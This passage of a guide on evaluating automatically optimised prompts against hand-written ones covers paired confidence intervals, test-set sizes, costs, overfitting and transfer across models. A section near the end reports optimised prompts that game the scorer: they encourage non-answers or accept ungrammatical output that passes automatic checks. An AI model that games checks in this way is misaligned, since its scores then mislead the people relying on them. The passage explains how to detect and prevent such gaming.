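Real searches show the same pattern. Mitra and Mahmud optimised 17 prompts with at most 32 validation items each, and the average gain was 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the test set. Their optimiser model also saw the validation items, so luck in selection isn't the only cause of the gap. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), which used 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, also reports a smaller gain on the test set and attributes the difference to selection on a small, noisy sample.

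A small validation set can hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right, but their scores differed by 8.3 points on 120 new items. Liu and colleagues chose prompts using slices of about 10 to 25 items. The median rank correlation between scores on these slices and scores on new items was only 0.20, although the chosen prompts still tended to beat the average candidate.

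### Testing the frozen prompts in several formats

The association now freezes both prompts and runs them on the 1,000 test requests in four formats. The wording and exemplars stay the same.

| Format | Hand-written (%) | Automatic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colons (used during development) | 78.0 | 81.0 |
| Dashes | 77.6 | 79.4 |
| Capitals | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| All on one line | 77.2 | 76.8 |
| Average | 77.8 | 79.0 |

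The automatic prompt leads by 3.0 points in the development format but by only 1.2 points on average across formats. Its scores also vary more between formats, with a spread of 4.2 points compared with 1.2 for the hand-written prompt. These numbers are invented, and a real comparison could just as easily show the opposite.

The association should decide before the test which row counts, or it will be tempted to pick the row with the result it prefers. It has chosen the average because its portals use different layouts. An organisation that controls its layout could choose one format using validation data and test only that one.

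### Comparing item by item

In the development format, the association's results look like this:

| | Automatic right | Automatic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written right | 725 | 55 |
| Hand-written wrong | 85 | 135 |

The two prompts disagree on 140 requests, and the automatic one wins 85 of these. To see whether a lead of 30 requests could be luck, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each item. Let $D_i$ be the automatic prompt's score on item $i$ minus the hand-written prompt's score. With $n$ items and an average difference $\bar D$, the standard error and the 95% confidence interval are

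$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(D_i-\bar D)^2},\qquad \bar D\pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$$

When every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is very nearly $\sqrt{(d-\bar D^2)/n}$, where $d$ is again the share of disagreements. Here that is $\sqrt{(0.14-0.0009)/1000}$, or 1.2 points, and the interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points. If the association treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of requests, the interval would run from −0.5 to 6.5 points, which includes zero. Pairing narrows the interval because many requests are easy for both prompts or hard for both.

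With four formats, the association first averages each request's difference over the formats, then applies the same formula to the 1,000 averages. If their standard deviation is 0.32, the standard error is 1.0 point and the interval for the 1.2-point lead runs from −0.8 to 3.2. Treating the 4,000 answers per prompt as independent would be a mistake, because it would shrink the interval to between just above zero and 2.4 and make a lead that may be luck look real.

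Miller found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, ignoring this grouping made the standard error a third of its correct size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases of a question as a group too, by resampling whole questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes intervals and significance tests from a table of individual scores.

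The association also reads the 140 requests on which the prompts disagree. Thirteen are real emergencies. The hand-written prompt caught nine of them, and the automatic prompt caught the other four. Thirteen cases are too few to prove a difference, but missing a gas leak is much worse than marking a routine repair urgent.

Such reading is worthwhile even when the total score barely changes. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay tests, the optimised prompt corrected eight answers and introduced nine new errors, so 17 of 49 outcomes changed but the score fell by only one. Rerunning the model also causes some changes. When Mitra and Mahmud tested an unchanged prompt twice on another task, one of 42 outcomes changed.

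### How many test items a three-point difference needs

The number depends mainly on how often the two prompts disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the test set needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

items, if answers are right or wrong and each prompt answers once.

| Disagreement | Items for 3 points | Items for 5 points |
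|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 150 |
| 10% | 860 | 310 |
| 14% | 1,210 | 430 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 620 |
| 30% | 2,610 | 930 |

In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, the starting and optimised prompts gave different results on 6% to 35% of test items. At those rates, a test would need about 550 to 3,000 items to detect a three-point difference. An organisation can estimate its own rate by running two draft prompts on the validation set.

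In Miller's worked example, 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference, assuming the model's answers add no noise of their own. With the noise Miller assumes in another example, a single answer per question would require about 3,900 questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb that replaces $d-\delta^2$ with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy, this gives about 1,400 questions. Wang derived the rule from pairs of models, so comparing two prompts on the same model may take fewer.

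Many published tests are much smaller. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) estimates that its 150 paired questions can detect only differences of about five or six points or more. When Liu and colleagues enlarged four test sets from 200 items to between 731 and 1,000, the typical standard error of a paired difference fell from 2.1 to 1.0 points. With those standard errors, the original sets could reliably detect a difference of about six points, and the enlarged sets a difference of about three.

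If you have few labeled questions, averaging the scores of several answers to each one can help. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 8 points to pass a paired significance test with one answer per question, but by only 2 to 4 points once enough answers are averaged. Averaging reduces the noise in the answers, but it can't make up for a test set that happens to contain unusual questions.

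### Counting the cost

Model calls are often the smallest expense in a comparison. Mitra and Mahmud's runs cost between $0.21 and $4.80 per benchmark and model, including the tests before and after. Lesort and colleagues spent about $800 on 141 searches and 24 baseline tests, or roughly $5 each. Calls cost more when the target model writes long answers or a second model has to judge them.

The search costs the association $12 in calls and takes three hours of staff time, while the coordinator's prompt costs $4 and takes ten hours. Labelling 1,400 requests at a minute each takes another 23 hours. The search uses some of those labels, but the association needs most of them to test either prompt. The automatic prompt is 1,200 tokens longer, so at 5,000 requests a month and a price of $0.40 per million tokens, it adds $2.40 a month.

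The hours already spent shouldn't affect which prompt the association uses now. No prompt is clearly better on average accuracy, so the association chooses the hand-written one, whose results varied less between formats and which caught more emergencies. The hours matter for the next task, where a search might give a similar result for less work.

### Signs that something went wrong

The association should expect a test score about three points below the validation score. A ten-point gap would be too large to come from luck in selection alone, and would suggest that the prompt fits the examples too closely or that the test requests are of a different kind. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% after a search with 30 training examples, while the unoptimised prompt scored 62.4%. That difference is too large to be noise, even though the test had only 50 questions.

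The prompt's text can also show signs of overfitting, which *TextReg* (2026) links to prompts that grow longer and collect narrow instructions about particular samples. Such a prompt may still do well on a test set from the same source but fail on a related task, so the association should include some recent requests in its test.

ProTeGi sometimes copied exemplars into its instructions, but such copying is easy to find. Mitra and Mahmud searched their prompts for any run of eight words that also appeared in the data. Sixteen of 19 prompts had none, and the others shared only a stock mathematical phrase or an answer template. This check misses paraphrases, so someone should also read the prompt. Copied working examples are acceptable if the human prompt writer could use them too, but copied validation items make the validation score meaningless.

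A prompt can also raise the score by evading the task, as APE's did by encouraging the model not to answer. Signs include more refusals, very short replies and instructions about the scoring program. One of BudgetAPO's prompts, for a task with strict rules about word positions, ranks those rules above natural grammar and gives the example "The new design appealing is...", which passes the automatic check but is ungrammatical.

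A better score makes evasion unprofitable. One of Mitra and Mahmud's tasks was to remove private details from a request before sending it to an outside model. They scored each result as

$$\frac{\text{quality}+1-\text{leakage}}{2}$$

and required at least 0.7. A rewrite that leaks nothing but leads to a useless answer scores 0.5 and fails, as does a perfect answer that leaks everything. An answer with a quality of only 0.4 still passes if nothing leaks, so the threshold needs care as well.

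### After a change of model

Optimised prompts may not work as well on a new model. Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt for each of seven models and tried it on the others. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, lowered the scores of five of the seven others. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a much weaker model, raised all seven scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles with that prompt, more than the 16.3% it averaged when the best method optimised prompts for it directly.

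Prompts don't always transfer well between models. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving prompts between 11 models lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points on a test of whether one text follows from another. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but generally by less, and a few did worse than the starting prompt.

How well an optimised prompt transfers to another model may depend on which part of the prompt the search changed. *APO-DD* (2026) optimised prompts for sorting chat messages into separate conversations on Qwen3.5-9B, then tested them on Gemma-4-12B. The optimised task instructions mostly still beat the starting prompt, but the optimised ways of presenting the chat mostly did worse than it. Few-shot prompts may also transfer better than instructions alone. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened exemplars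 as far as possible for each of six models and found that most still worked on the other models, though longer ones were more reliable.

None of these five studies tested a carefully written human prompt on a different model as well, so they don't show that automatic prompts suffer more from the switch. The APE paper did make that comparison in 2022, and human instructions lost less performance.

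Before switching models, the association should rerun both frozen prompts on its test requests with the new model, because the other prompt may now do better. The 8,000 calls cost a few dollars. If the association then reads the errors and revises either prompt, those requests become working examples, and the next test will need new ones.
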